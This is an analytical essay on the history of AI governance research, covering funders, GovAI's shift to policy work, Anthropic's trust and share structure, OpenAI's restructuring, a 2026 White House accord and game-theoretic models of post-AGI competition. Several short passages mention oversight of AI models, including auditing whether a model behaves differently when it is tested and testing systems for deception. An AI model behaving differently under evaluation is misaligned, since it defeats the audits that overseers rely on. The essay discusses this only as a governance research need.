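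Adoption would also have been unusually difficult. Dafoe's question assumed cooperation, so many of the answers need several governments to adopt them together. Nunn and Lugar needed votes in Congress and Soviet successor states willing to accept help, while a shared authority over AI would need the agreement of at least the US and Chinese governments.

A detailed plan for governance after AGI that has no user for twenty years will probably describe the wrong technology by then. Defenders of such plans might cite H. G. Wells, whose 1913 thoughts on atomic bombs had no user until Szilard took them up decades later, but Wells offered only a general aim.

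### Sign uncertainty

Funders usually can't aim directly at a good future, so they choose intermediate goals, such as a regulation or a safety practice, that should make the final outcome better. They also worried about sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether reaching such a goal would do good or harm. Muehlhauser's first example was tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Another was faster AI development in general. Economic growth might make politics less of a struggle over fixed shares, but researchers would have less time to find solutions to the dangers.

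He showed the cost of this with a small calculation. Suppose a grant of $1 million has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit, and otherwise does nothing. The expected yield is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one for every $25,000. Now suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that the grant does 100 units of harm. The expected yield is then

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20

or one unit for every $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but each unit of benefit costs twice as much. The last two rows below extend the example.

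| Chance of benefit | Chance of harm | Expected yield | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | none | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 units | no price buys one |

A funder with a minimum return per dollar will therefore turn down many goals that would more likely than not do some good. Muehlhauser had met this problem more often in AI governance than in technical AI safety work. Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals at the time because its expectations about their effects were still changing so much.

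Uncertainty about whether research on ideals would help or harm is a weaker objection than it first appears. A constitution that nobody reads does no harm, and a funder that hopes for a few great successes can accept many grants that achieve nothing. The risk of harm grows as governments become more likely to adopt a design. If they adopted only half of it, such as the shutdown authority without its court, they could end up worse off than with neither.

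Research on ideals could also help with the problem, since whether a regulation is good depends partly on where it leads. Suppose a perfect study showed the funder beforehand which of the three results in Muehlhauser's second case would follow. The funder would then make the grant only when it would do good, spending $400,000 on average for an expected 40 units, or $10,000 per unit before the cost of the study. Open Philanthropy therefore had reason to fund research on which intermediate goals are worth reaching, and it did. But a study is worth this much only if it shows which result would follow. In Muehlhauser's example of regulation, the uncertainty is about how foreign developers would respond to a Western law, and someone who knew the best final arrangement would still have to find that out.

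### Written answers and trained people

Dafoe had a way to defend research that has no reader yet. He divided the path to impact into two stages. Research first creates assets, and later a chief executive, diplomat or head of state uses them to make a decision. In what he called the product model, the asset is a written answer to a specific question. Research on COVID-19 vaccines fits this model well, because it was clear from the start what the product was for. In the field-building model, most of the value lies in the people involved. They become more competent and earn officials' trust, and a project trains junior researchers and helps them find jobs.

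He estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product. For technical AI safety, he thought the product accounted for a larger share of the value, though still less than half. He offered no data for either figure. He remarked that researchers have an incentive to talk up their products, because grants and careers depend on them, but the director of an institute that trains researchers has an incentive to favour the field-building model. The story of Nunn and Lugar gives that model some support, because Carter's presence when the aides wrote a bill mattered as well as his report.

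Suppose the estimate is right, and a good study of chip suppliers is worth 100 units, 20 for the report and 80 for everything else. A study of post-AGI constitutions that developed people equally well would still be worth 80, even if its report were useless. Under a pure product model, where only the report counts, it would be worth nothing. Work on ideals therefore looks much better under the field-building model than under the product model, but that doesn't make it the best choice.

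The other 80 units are probably not equal, however. Dafoe thought the best way to build a field may still be to aim for good research products, much as governments award science grants on merit even though they justify the spending by the skills and businesses that result. A supervisor can check a junior researcher's count of chip suppliers, and an official who relies on it will soon learn whether it was right. Neither can check a constitution for 2060 in this way, so writing one is a poor test of judgement. But the subject might attract constitutional lawyers and political theorists who would never work on chips, and Dafoe had wanted to recruit scholars like these.

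However, he thought the product model became more appropriate as a problem grew urgent and demanded a written solution. His most extreme example was drafting the constitution of an important new institution, and even then he expected the drafters' unwritten knowledge to matter. On this view, people would eventually want a written answer about ideal governance more than almost anything else the field could produce, but in 2020 hardly anyone was ready to use one.

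### Companies that wanted advice

Some people were closer to needing answers than the field assumed. In 2022 Karnofsky counted more than three organisations that had at least strongly considered unusual governance and whose heads he could not send to an expert. He did not name them. He knew two leading AI companies well, because he sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so his sample may not represent organisations in general.

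He considered the obvious ways to govern a company whose AI might change the world and found a problem with each. Shareholder control would let investors make decisions that affect everyone. A nonprofit board answers to nobody in particular, and a company without shareholders struggles to raise money. Founders can keep enough shares to stay in charge permanently, which he compared to a dictatorship. Giving everyone in the world a vote would hardly suit a small firm whose work few people understand.

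These company heads had power, had a decision still to make, and were willing to adopt something new, but they lacked a research finding to use. Karnofsky had seen people throw together the best system they could, mostly from common parts, and hope to work out the rest later. He thought this was right under the circumstances, but it made him nervous because governance gets harder to redesign as more parties gain a stake in it.

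### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic had begun working on an answer before Karnofsky wrote. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023, and Anthropic used the time until then to improve the legal structure.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the result as the company's outside lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It combines existing legal forms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The founders wanted more than this permission, because in an ordinary company only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. So the company created a special class of shares and gave them to a purpose trust, which trustees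 manage for a purpose instead of for named beneficiaries. The shares let five trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, as the directors of a hospital might.

One of the hardest parts was deciding how easy the arrangement should be to change. Anthropic wanted it to be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but also thought that people rarely get such arrangements right the first time. The trustees can agree changes with the board or the stockholders. A large enough majority of stockholders can also make changes without the trustees, and the required majority grows over time. Elkins and colleagues had studied the same dilemma in national constitutions, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers cited such work.

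The company used textbook economics to argue for a trust. It expected AI to have very large externalities, meaning costs and benefits for people who are not party to a transaction, and ordinary corporate governance does little for those people. It credited scholars and practitioners of corporate governance for the design. One of its advisers, Noah Feldman of Harvard, is a constitutional scholar who had earlier proposed what became Facebook's Oversight Board. He may be the closest to the expert Karnofsky was looking for. There is no sign that Dafoe's cluster or the twelve desiderata played a part.

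The field may have contributed people instead. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center; Jason Matheny, who had founded a think tank on technology and security with Open Philanthropy's money; and the interim head of an effective altruist charity. Dafoe's field-building model would predict something like this, although none of the three was known for work on ideal institutions. By October 2026 only one of the original five trustees remained, and the other trustees were a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a physicist and the head of a national security think tank.

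That month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described a second layer of control. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of directors not chosen by the trust. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes will be split in the same proportions as the public's. The share will disappear once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. From then on, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers.

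Unequal voting shares are not new, and 41 per cent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic thus combined a trust with founder control, one of the options Karnofsky had found inadequate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. If they can, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees side with it, and nobody has yet seen it try. In mid-November the share sale had not yet happened, and ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, expected the new pressure for profit to test the company's commitment.

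### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a subsidiary that the nonprofit's directors controlled. In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. The charter gave the board the power to dismiss him, but the staff were able to get the decision reversed because the company could not operate without them. A company whose AI did the research might be able to ignore a threat to leave.

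In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, denied that anyone had picked this structure as the ideal. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the original nonprofit form and the need for money had limited the choices, and that the result was "the best that could have been done, given the constraints". This is one critic's account, but it matches Karnofsky's warning that early choices become hard to revise.

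Fried and Idan Reiter judged such arrangements by comparing cases, and found only three companies that had ever given people charged with protecting a mission the power to override investors. The first was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which got an independent board when Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of its Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights, which the board had tried to prevent. OpenAI's directors likewise ended up with less influence over safety than they had before they acted.

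Fried preferred Anthropic's trust because a supermajority of investors can abolish it, which he expected would keep the trustees from pushing too far. He said this in June, before the company published the details of the founders' share. Three cases are very few, and the same provision could also stop the trustees from acting in the emergency they exist to handle. But this is the kind of research Karnofsky had asked for, a record of what went wrong when companies tried unusual rules. It appeared after both AI companies had made their main choices.

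### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what they called super intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarized its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised four layers of control:

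- internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to check that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again
- an independent committee of the board to make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* called the idea behind it familiar from finance and other industries. Its layers look much like those in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting fraud at Enron. Under that law, managers of listed companies assess their own financial controls, outside auditors check the assessment at the larger companies, and a committee of independent directors oversees the auditors.

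The accord came together very quickly. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that he pitched it at the dinner and then wrote the draft. A drafter with so little time will use ideas that already exist. The economist Milton Friedman made this point about crises in general, and defenders of early work on ideals can use it here, since a good design for governing AGI would have had to exist before the dinner to get into the draft.

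None of these reports traces the accord to research on ideals. If AI governance research influenced it at all, that research was more likely work on nearer problems. A 2020 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues recommended outside audits of AI developers, and Muehlhauser listed it that year among the work he had found helpful. But Zuckerberg could as easily have taken the idea of audits from Meta's own accountants.

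The signatories still have to decide what the auditors must test and who the auditors will be, and they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Research that informs these decisions would therefore have known readers. For instance, the signatories need to know how an outsider can tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, and they would not learn that from a constitution for the world after AGI.

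## The turn to policy-relevant work around 2020

AI governance researchers were writing for specific readers well before the White House accord. Between 2019 and 2022, the field's largest funder and two of its best-known institutes put much of their new money and staff into questions that officials were already asking. Nobody announced an end to research on ideal governance, so any explanation of what happened to it has to rely on grants, job titles and publication lists. These records show which work grew more clearly than they show why research on ideal governance did not.

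### A think tank for security officials

The largest step came in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET is a Washington think tank that studies AI and related technologies for security policymakers. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. CSET's analysts worked on questions such as where China gets its chip-making equipment and how visa rules affect the supply of AI researchers.

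Dafoe's institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), was much smaller. According to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia, it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, and less than $1 million from two other funders. The CSET grant was about eighteen times Open Philanthropy's total for GovAI. That total may leave out money that reached GovAI through the Future of Humanity Institute, and a think tank with dozens of staff costs more than a small group of academics. The ratio is therefore only a rough guide to what the funder preferred, though a better one to where a new researcher could find a job.

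### Open Philanthropy's priorities

Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance grants, explained them in the late 2020 post that began with Nunn and Lugar. Open Philanthropy mainly paid for four kinds of work:

- research on how AI might develop and which intermediate goals would help, including grants to GovAI
- research and advocacy for goals it already believed in, such as better methods for making sure that an advanced AI system is safe
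- scholarships, career advice and other support for people entering the field
- training and advice for governments and companies, including grants to CSET and the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank.

Muehlhauser also listed work he had found helpful, regardless of who had funded it. The list included writings on how to manage competition over AI without catastrophic accidents, data on chip supply chains and the AI workforce, a seminar series for congressional staff, three newsletters, and career guides. Nothing on the list was a study of which institutions a world with AGI should have. The closest was probably a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed that AI companies commit in advance to sharing extremely large profits.

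He expected some future grants to support explicit analysis of AI's very long-run effects, but he expected much of the money to go to "more immediate, tractable issues", as long as the work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome. He did not define "tractable", but elsewhere in the post he wrote that the problems of transformative AI may be intractable "until a later time", so he seems to have thought some of them would get easier.

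Open Philanthropy was openly willing to fund near-term work, but it did not say it would stop funding long-run work. A researcher choosing between a paper on export controls and one on post-AGI constitutions might well have guessed that the export controls paper had a better chance of a grant. This is an inference about how applicants reacted, and confirming it would require a record of rejected proposals.

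In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recalled that Open Philanthropy gave its early grantees a lot of freedom to pursue whatever they thought promising. It funded many people who disagreed about the risks and the best response. If grantees had that freedom, GovAI's researchers could probably have chosen to do more work on ideals, and their own choices matter as much as the funder's stated priorities in explaining why they did not.

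### Muehlhauser's three bottlenecks

Muehlhauser wrote more candidly for other effective altruists in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (July 2021), stressing that the views were his own. Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough AI governance grants that met its standard, so a general shortage of money does not explain what the field left undone. He blamed three bottlenecks.

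One problem was a lack of people. Muehlhauser was looking for longtermists, who give great weight to how today's choices affect the far future, and he estimated that there were only a few thousand in the world. He started from about 6,500 active effective altruists and a 2019 survey in which 40 per cent named the long-term future as their top cause, which gives about 2,600. Far fewer had the skills for AI governance, so most of the grants had gone to people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists.

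Another was a lack of strategic clarity about which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues and found very little agreement, even on whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He thought they might agree less than they had a few years earlier, partly because the field now had more veterans and so more opinions. People working on pandemics for the same funder had found it easier to agree on a strategy.

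The research was still held back because Open Philanthropy could not easily outsource it. Sometimes the subject was too dangerous to discuss widely. More often, people with other concerns would approach the same question from a different angle. For example, an economist asked to study concentration in the AI industry might look at prices, while a longtermist funder wanted to know whether one company could become powerful enough to ignore governments.

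These bottlenecks reinforce one another. If Open Philanthropy had known which goals to pursue, it could have paid any competent person to pursue them. It needed research to find out, but few people could do that research, and it was hard to write instructions that would let anyone else do it.

This last difficulty is extreme for ideal governance, since a constitutional lawyer and an AI researcher asked for the best constitution after AGI might answer two quite different questions. But Muehlhauser did not apply his argument to ideal governance. The same bottlenecks also affected research on when transformative AI will arrive, yet that research produced several long reports in those years, so the bottlenecks can't be the whole reason work on ideals produced so little.

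### Careers for a crunch time

Muehlhauser advised longtermists to prepare for decisions that other people were not yet ready to make. Because goals were so unclear, he thought they should choose jobs partly for the skills and credibility they would gain. He suggested planning for a "crunch time", a period when people would make the most important decisions about transformative AI. If one came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last from 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the key decisions to come from security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, from technology companies with huge computing resources, and perhaps from a few chip firms.

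He advised most readers who still wanted to research strategy to first study widely, talk to veterans of the field, and work in an important government or a leading AI company, ideally both. Otherwise, they could take on narrow questions chosen by someone with that experience. He warned that several people, himself included, had been trying for years to clarify the strategy and had not clearly succeeded.

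A political theorist who followed this advice in 2021 would probably have gone to work in a ministry instead of drafting constitutions. However, Muehlhauser still found some work on distant futures useful. He named three groups of research since 2015 that had taught him the most about the subject: forecasts of AI progress and economic growth, CSET's studies of chip supply chains, and Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Hanson predicts how a society of machine minds would work and doesn't recommend institutions for it, but his book is as speculative as any constitution for AGI would be.

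### GovAI leaves Oxford

GovAI grew out of a research group that started at Yale in 2016 and a programme at Oxford in 2017. In 2021 Dafoe took a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI explained in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* that Oxford would not let him keep his post there as well, and that its status as a university centre depended on his appointment. It had already considered setting up a nonprofit to reduce its administrative costs, and most of its members worked elsewhere. GovAI relaunched on 29 October 2021, with Ben Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as president, an advisory role.

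The most direct evidence of a turn comes from the discussion below the first announcement. A reader asked whether GovAI could still study the regulation of AI companies if an employee of one of them helped lead it. Someone from the institute replied that most of its work had been fairly foundational, but that in the past one or two years it had done more research that might give policymakers concrete advice. They said this was because the field was maturing, policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some people at GovAI were interested in more policy-relevant work. By this account, the change began in 2019 or 2020, before Dafoe left.

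GovAI also wrote in the announcement that it was "especially interested in growing our expertise in institutional design", which suggests it had not given up on designing institutions. But when it introduced its new team in October, nobody had institutional design in their job title. The titles covered policy, strategy, surveys, economics, applied research and strategic modelling. Titles are weak evidence of what people work on, because someone who models international rivalry may also study how treaties should work.

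GovAI said in October that its core research would stay largely the same and that it would explore giving more policy advice. Anderljung, then its head of operations and policy engagement, had already described advising decision makers as part of GovAI's work when he introduced the 2018 annual report. The turn to policy was clearer in 2022, when GovAI set up a policy team to work out what governments and AI companies should do over the next few years to prepare for advanced AI.

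### GovAI's research in 2021

Dafoe's successor, Garfinkel, published a list of the institute's research for 2021. It has 24 items, not counting essays, talks and separate work by affiliates.

| Subject | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political science and international relations | 7 | Which technologies states should treat as strategic |
| Law and policy | 6 | Powers the US government already has over AI |
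| Economics | 4 | Growth and wages under transformative AI |
| Surveys | 2 | AI researchers' views on governance |
| Cooperative AI | 2 | How AI could help people to cooperate |
| Computer science and other technologies | 2 | Possible political effects of new cryptography |
| History | 1 | Lessons from the Baruch Plan |

Only one of the 24 items, or about 4 per cent, is mainly about building lasting institutions. It is an article by Dafoe and Alexis Carlier on new institutions for AI governance. Its abstract, on GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page, describes much of the field's work as "preparation for a constitutional moment", when people have a chance to create institutions that last. Dafoe had evidently not lost interest in the question, but the article mostly describes institutions that were emerging at the time and does not design one for a world with AGI. A more generous count that included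 the papers on economic growth, cryptography and the Baruch Plan would raise the total to four, or 17 per cent.

Policy advice was not the institute's main output either. Law and policy made up a quarter of the list, and the larger political science group included papers on reputation and coercion in international crises, which few AI regulators would need. The list also covers only one year, so it can't show a trend.

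Garfinkel singled out *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for praise. GovAI had placed this paper, by Dafoe and colleagues, first in its research list for 2020, and it led to a $15 million foundation for research on cooperative intelligence. Research in Dafoe's ideal governance cluster had been about what people would build if they could cooperate, whereas researchers on cooperative AI studied how to make AI systems better at cooperating and at helping people cooperate. They could test their answers in experiments, and their work attracted several times as much money as GovAI had received from Open Philanthropy.

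### A survey of intermediate goals

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a survey of people in the field about its possible goals. In October and November 2022 the organisers invited 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47 per cent) responded. Respondents described their overall plan for reaching a good outcome from transformative AI. They also said how they would feel about funders supporting each intermediate goal on a list, and could suggest others.

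The organisers shared the results on request and set rules for passing them on. The public therefore can't see how the goals ranked or check whether any concerned post-AGI institutions. A survey of intermediate goals would tend to leave such institutions out anyway, because it covers steps towards a good outcome more than the outcome itself. Respondents could still mention them when answering the question about overall plans.

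OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just as the survey ended. Within months, governments were considering measures that had seemed remote when respondents judged the goals, so the survey is better evidence about the field before ChatGPT than about its priorities in 2023.

### Maas's map of the field

By 2023 there was enough research to map, and *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) collected work on advanced AI along with studies of present-day AI and older technologies that might offer lessons. It covered "ideal AI governance" briefly, under ethics and political theory, and listed three topics: what makes a governance regime good, how to weigh different good outcomes after transformative AI, and which goals and trade-offs matter in designing international institutions.

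The review has 796 notes, which give a rough idea of where the literature was.

| Subject | Notes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from history | 152 | 19% |
| Specific policy proposals | 62 | 8% |
| When advanced AI might arrive | 40 | 5% |
| Ideal AI governance | 5 | 0.6% |

One note can cite several works, so these are not counts of papers. Maas also thought he had captured at most about 70 per cent of the research on many of the questions, partly because much of it was unpublished.

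Some work on institutions appears in policy proposals, such as those for an international research centre modelled on CERN, a global limit on the computing power used for AI, and an organisation that would certify whether countries meet international safety standards. These were meant mostly to keep AI development safe. A global limit on computing power might get humanity safely to AGI, but it would not settle who should hold power afterwards, or how to count the votes of digital minds.

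In Dafoe's 2018 agenda, ideal governance had three of the 118 footnotes, or 2.5 per cent. By Maas's figures, its share in 2023 was about a quarter of that, but the number of notes had risen to five. The two documents differ in purpose, and numbers this small could easily mislead. Still, they are consistent with research on ideal governance having stayed about the same size since then while newcomers to the field worked on other things.

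Not all of the newcomers had turned to practical proposals, either. Maas observed that the field had produced more organised literature on the nature of the problem than on concrete policies to deal with it.

### Why the other work grew

The difficulty of the questions is a good explanation for why research on ideal governance was small to begin with. Dafoe called it the least developed cluster in 2018, before CSET existed and before GovAI noticed its own shift towards policy. But designing a post-AGI constitution was no harder in 2020 than in 2018, so difficulty alone can't explain why policy work grew when it did. GovAI didn't give difficulty as a reason either. Muehlhauser came closest to doing so, but he was writing about transformative AI in general.

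Demand from governments fits the timing better, and it is one of the reasons GovAI gave. In August 2018, five months before the CSET grant, Congress created a commission on AI and national security. In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on AI and asked for comments, which GovAI submitted. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. People with views on how to regulate AI could now submit them to officials by a set deadline. Demand is only part of the explanation, because Open Philanthropy was also creating a supply of researchers whom officials might later consult.

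Staff moves probably mattered less. Dafoe left for DeepMind after GovAI had begun doing more policy-relevant research, so his departure can't have started the change. Carrick Flynn, who had written the desiderata paper with Bostrom and Dafoe, went to work at CSET and ran for Congress in 2022. So few people worked on ideal governance that losing one or two could have slowed it a great deal. But only one of the 17 publications featured on Dafoe's GovAI page, the article with Carlier, is mainly about building institutions. The others cover topics such as technology races, public attitudes, military power and contact-tracing apps. The page shows only a selection, but it suggests he spent most of his research time on other questions before he left.

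Capable language models arrived too late to have caused the turn, although they may have sped it up. Specialists noticed GPT-3 in 2020, and Muehlhauser included OpenAI's work on it among the research he found most informative. ChatGPT came after the CSET grant, both of Muehlhauser's posts, GovAI's relaunch and its new policy team. It had a much larger effect on the next period, when officials began asking for advice on licensing and testing the most capable models.

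Berger and Oehlsen described how Open Philanthropy came to organise its grants around measuring what AI systems can do, developing safeguards, and training people to respond. Research on possible international institutions was one item among the safeguards. The new models made AGI seem closer, which might have revived interest in ideal governance, but they also gave researchers real systems to test for deception or for help with biological weapons. Funders who had once struggled to find good grants had many more to choose from.

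## Questions that became researchable when narrowed

While testing and safeguards attracted most of the new funding, a few researchers returned to studying the world after AGI. Most of them replaced the question of which institutions would be best with narrower questions they had methods to answer, and accepted that the answers would cover less.

In July 2025 the computer scientist David Duvenaud and three colleagues held a workshop in Vancouver on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria". In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by leaving the arrangement on their own. The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), included the question "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". This is easier to study than which arrangement is best, because researchers can list who might want to leave an arrangement, estimate what they would gain, and work out whether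 they would go.

In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible future in which human interests still count after AGI. He also wished the workshop's organisers had pushed speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones.

Researchers have narrowed the subject in several ways:

| Broad question | Narrowed question | Method |
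|---|---|---|
| Which form of government would be best for citizens? | When has new technology pushed states to treat citizens worse? | Historical comparison |
| Can a good society survive competition? | Under what conditions is protecting citizens a stable policy for rival states? | Formal model |
| How should the world govern AGI? | How did governments set up an earlier body to run a strategic technology? | Case study |
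| What would be the best world government? | If the first AGI project became one, which features would matter more? | Conditional analysis |

### Bronze, iron and the welfare of citizens

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, spoke at the workshop about joint work with Dafoe. Seven years after publishing his agenda, Dafoe was studying what happens to citizens when states compete.

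*Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) records an argument that a state's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well the state competes, so competition selects some institutions over others over time. According to the argument, if competition is fierce enough, even a technology that looks harmless can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare.

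MacInnes and colleagues had published a model of this in 2024, in an article called *Anarchy as Architect*. As The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and the social contract, explains it, each possible society has a level of welfare and a level of competitiveness, and only the more competitive ones survive. These invented numbers show how a new technology can make a better society possible and still leave people worse off:

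| Society | Welfare | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 6 | 6 |
| Made possible by the technology, humane | 8 | 5 |
| Made possible by the technology, harsh | 3 | 9 |

Suppose a society survives only if its competitiveness is within two points of the strongest society's. Once the harsh society exists, with a competitiveness of 9, the other two need at least 7 to survive, and neither has that much. Only the harsh society remains, so welfare falls from 6 to 3, even though the technology also made a society with a welfare of 8 possible.

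The historical evidence includes the change from bronze to iron. Bronze weapons were very effective, but the metal was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot riders could get them, and power became centralised. Iron later allowed states to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariot elite, power spread out, and economic inequality fell.

A modern parallel is the rentier state, which gets more of its income from sources such as oil than from taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) argues that such states come to depend less on their citizens, and that AI could have a similar effect by replacing workers, officials and soldiers.

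This question does fairly well on the three tests of tractability. Archaeologists can estimate inequality from the sizes of houses and the contents of graves, and other scholars can dispute the estimates. Separating causes is harder, because rulers who were already powerful may have been best able to obtain bronze. Researchers would also have to measure competition separately, for instance by how often states conquered one another. Otherwise, if a state kept its protections after a new weapon appeared, a defender of the theory could always say that competition wasn't "fierce enough". Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong", and a separate measure would help to answer that.

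If the theory is right, it identifies a pressure that any constitution would have to withstand, but it doesn't determine which constitution a designer should write.

### Patell's reply

Liam Patell of GovAI answered MacInnes at the same workshop, in a talk of about six minutes. He used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition can leave citizens' welfare intact under some conditions, such as when only two states compete.

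In evolutionary game theory, each player has a strategy and a payoff that depends on what the other players do. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, because players copy them or because unsuccessful players disappear. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) applies this method to a different problem and measures social welfare by the average payoff once the strategies have settled. In Patell's talk, the players are states. A state can do well while its citizens do badly, so a model of this kind has to track how both are doing.

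The institute's summary of the talk includes the two-state condition but not the payoffs. The following invented game shows one way the number of states could matter. In each round, every state either protects its citizens or strips them of protections to put more into competing. Each state gets 3 if all protect and 1 if all strip. A state that strips while the others protect gets 3 and takes another 2 from each rival. After every round, the rivalry continues with probability *w*.

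Suppose that each state protects its citizens until another state strips, and then strips for good. With *n* states, one that always protects expects a total of 3/(1 − *w*). One that strips at once gets 3 + 2(*n* − 1) in the first round and 1 in every later round. Protecting is the better choice if

3/(1 − *w*) > 3 + 2(*n* − 1) + *w*/(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to

*w* > 1 − 1/*n*

With two states, *w* has to be above one half, and with ten it has to be above nine tenths. This means protection is stable if the states expect the rivalry to last more than *n* rounds. A state with more rivals has more to gain from striking first, so a larger group has to expect a longer rivalry for everyone to hold back.

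Stable policies can still be out of reach. Take many pairs of states with *w* = 0.8, and suppose that a state which protects its citizens while its rival strips gets nothing in that round. Let *x* be the share of states that protect until provoked, with the rest always stripping. The protectors then average 4 + 11*x* and the strippers 5 + 4*x*. In the standard equation for how strategies spread, *x* changes at the rate

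d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(7*x* − 1)

This is positive only if *x* is above one seventh. If less than a seventh of states protect their citizens at the start, protection dies out, even though it would have lasted if it had been common.

*From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI governance and the evolution of institutions, discusses tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. This strategy can keep players cooperating without a central authority, partly because they only have to remember one round.

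All this assumes the victim survives to respond. If the first state to strip conquered the other and then earned 5 in every round, it would expect 5/(1 − *w*), which is more than 3/(1 − *w*) for any *w*. Two states would then be no safer than ten. So MacInnes and Patell could both be right about different kinds of competition. It matters a great deal whether AGI would let one state defeat another before the other could react.

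Readers need the payoffs to check a result like Patell's, since changing one payoff can reverse it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) states the conditions for its conclusion. In its model of technology races, a lagging state will not use a risky technology before it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. Anyone who doubts this can check the derivation or dispute an assumption.

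A model of this kind is well posed and easy to check, and researchers can use it to distinguish between rival answers once everyone accepts the payoffs. But it reduces a constitution to a choice between protecting and stripping, and doesn't address who counts as a citizen.

The question stayed open at the next workshops. In San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge gave a talk, later published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), on whether human values could survive in a world of many competing AIs. The organisers of the May 2026 workshop in Berkeley asked in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) whether any equilibria "preserve non-competitive human values".

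### Intelsat as a precedent

No international body has run an AGI project, but governments have set up bodies to run other technologies. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill studied Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. People looking for precedents had mostly chosen the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hadshar and MacAskill expected AGI, like satellites, to be a mainly commercial technology that governments also care about for strategic reasons.

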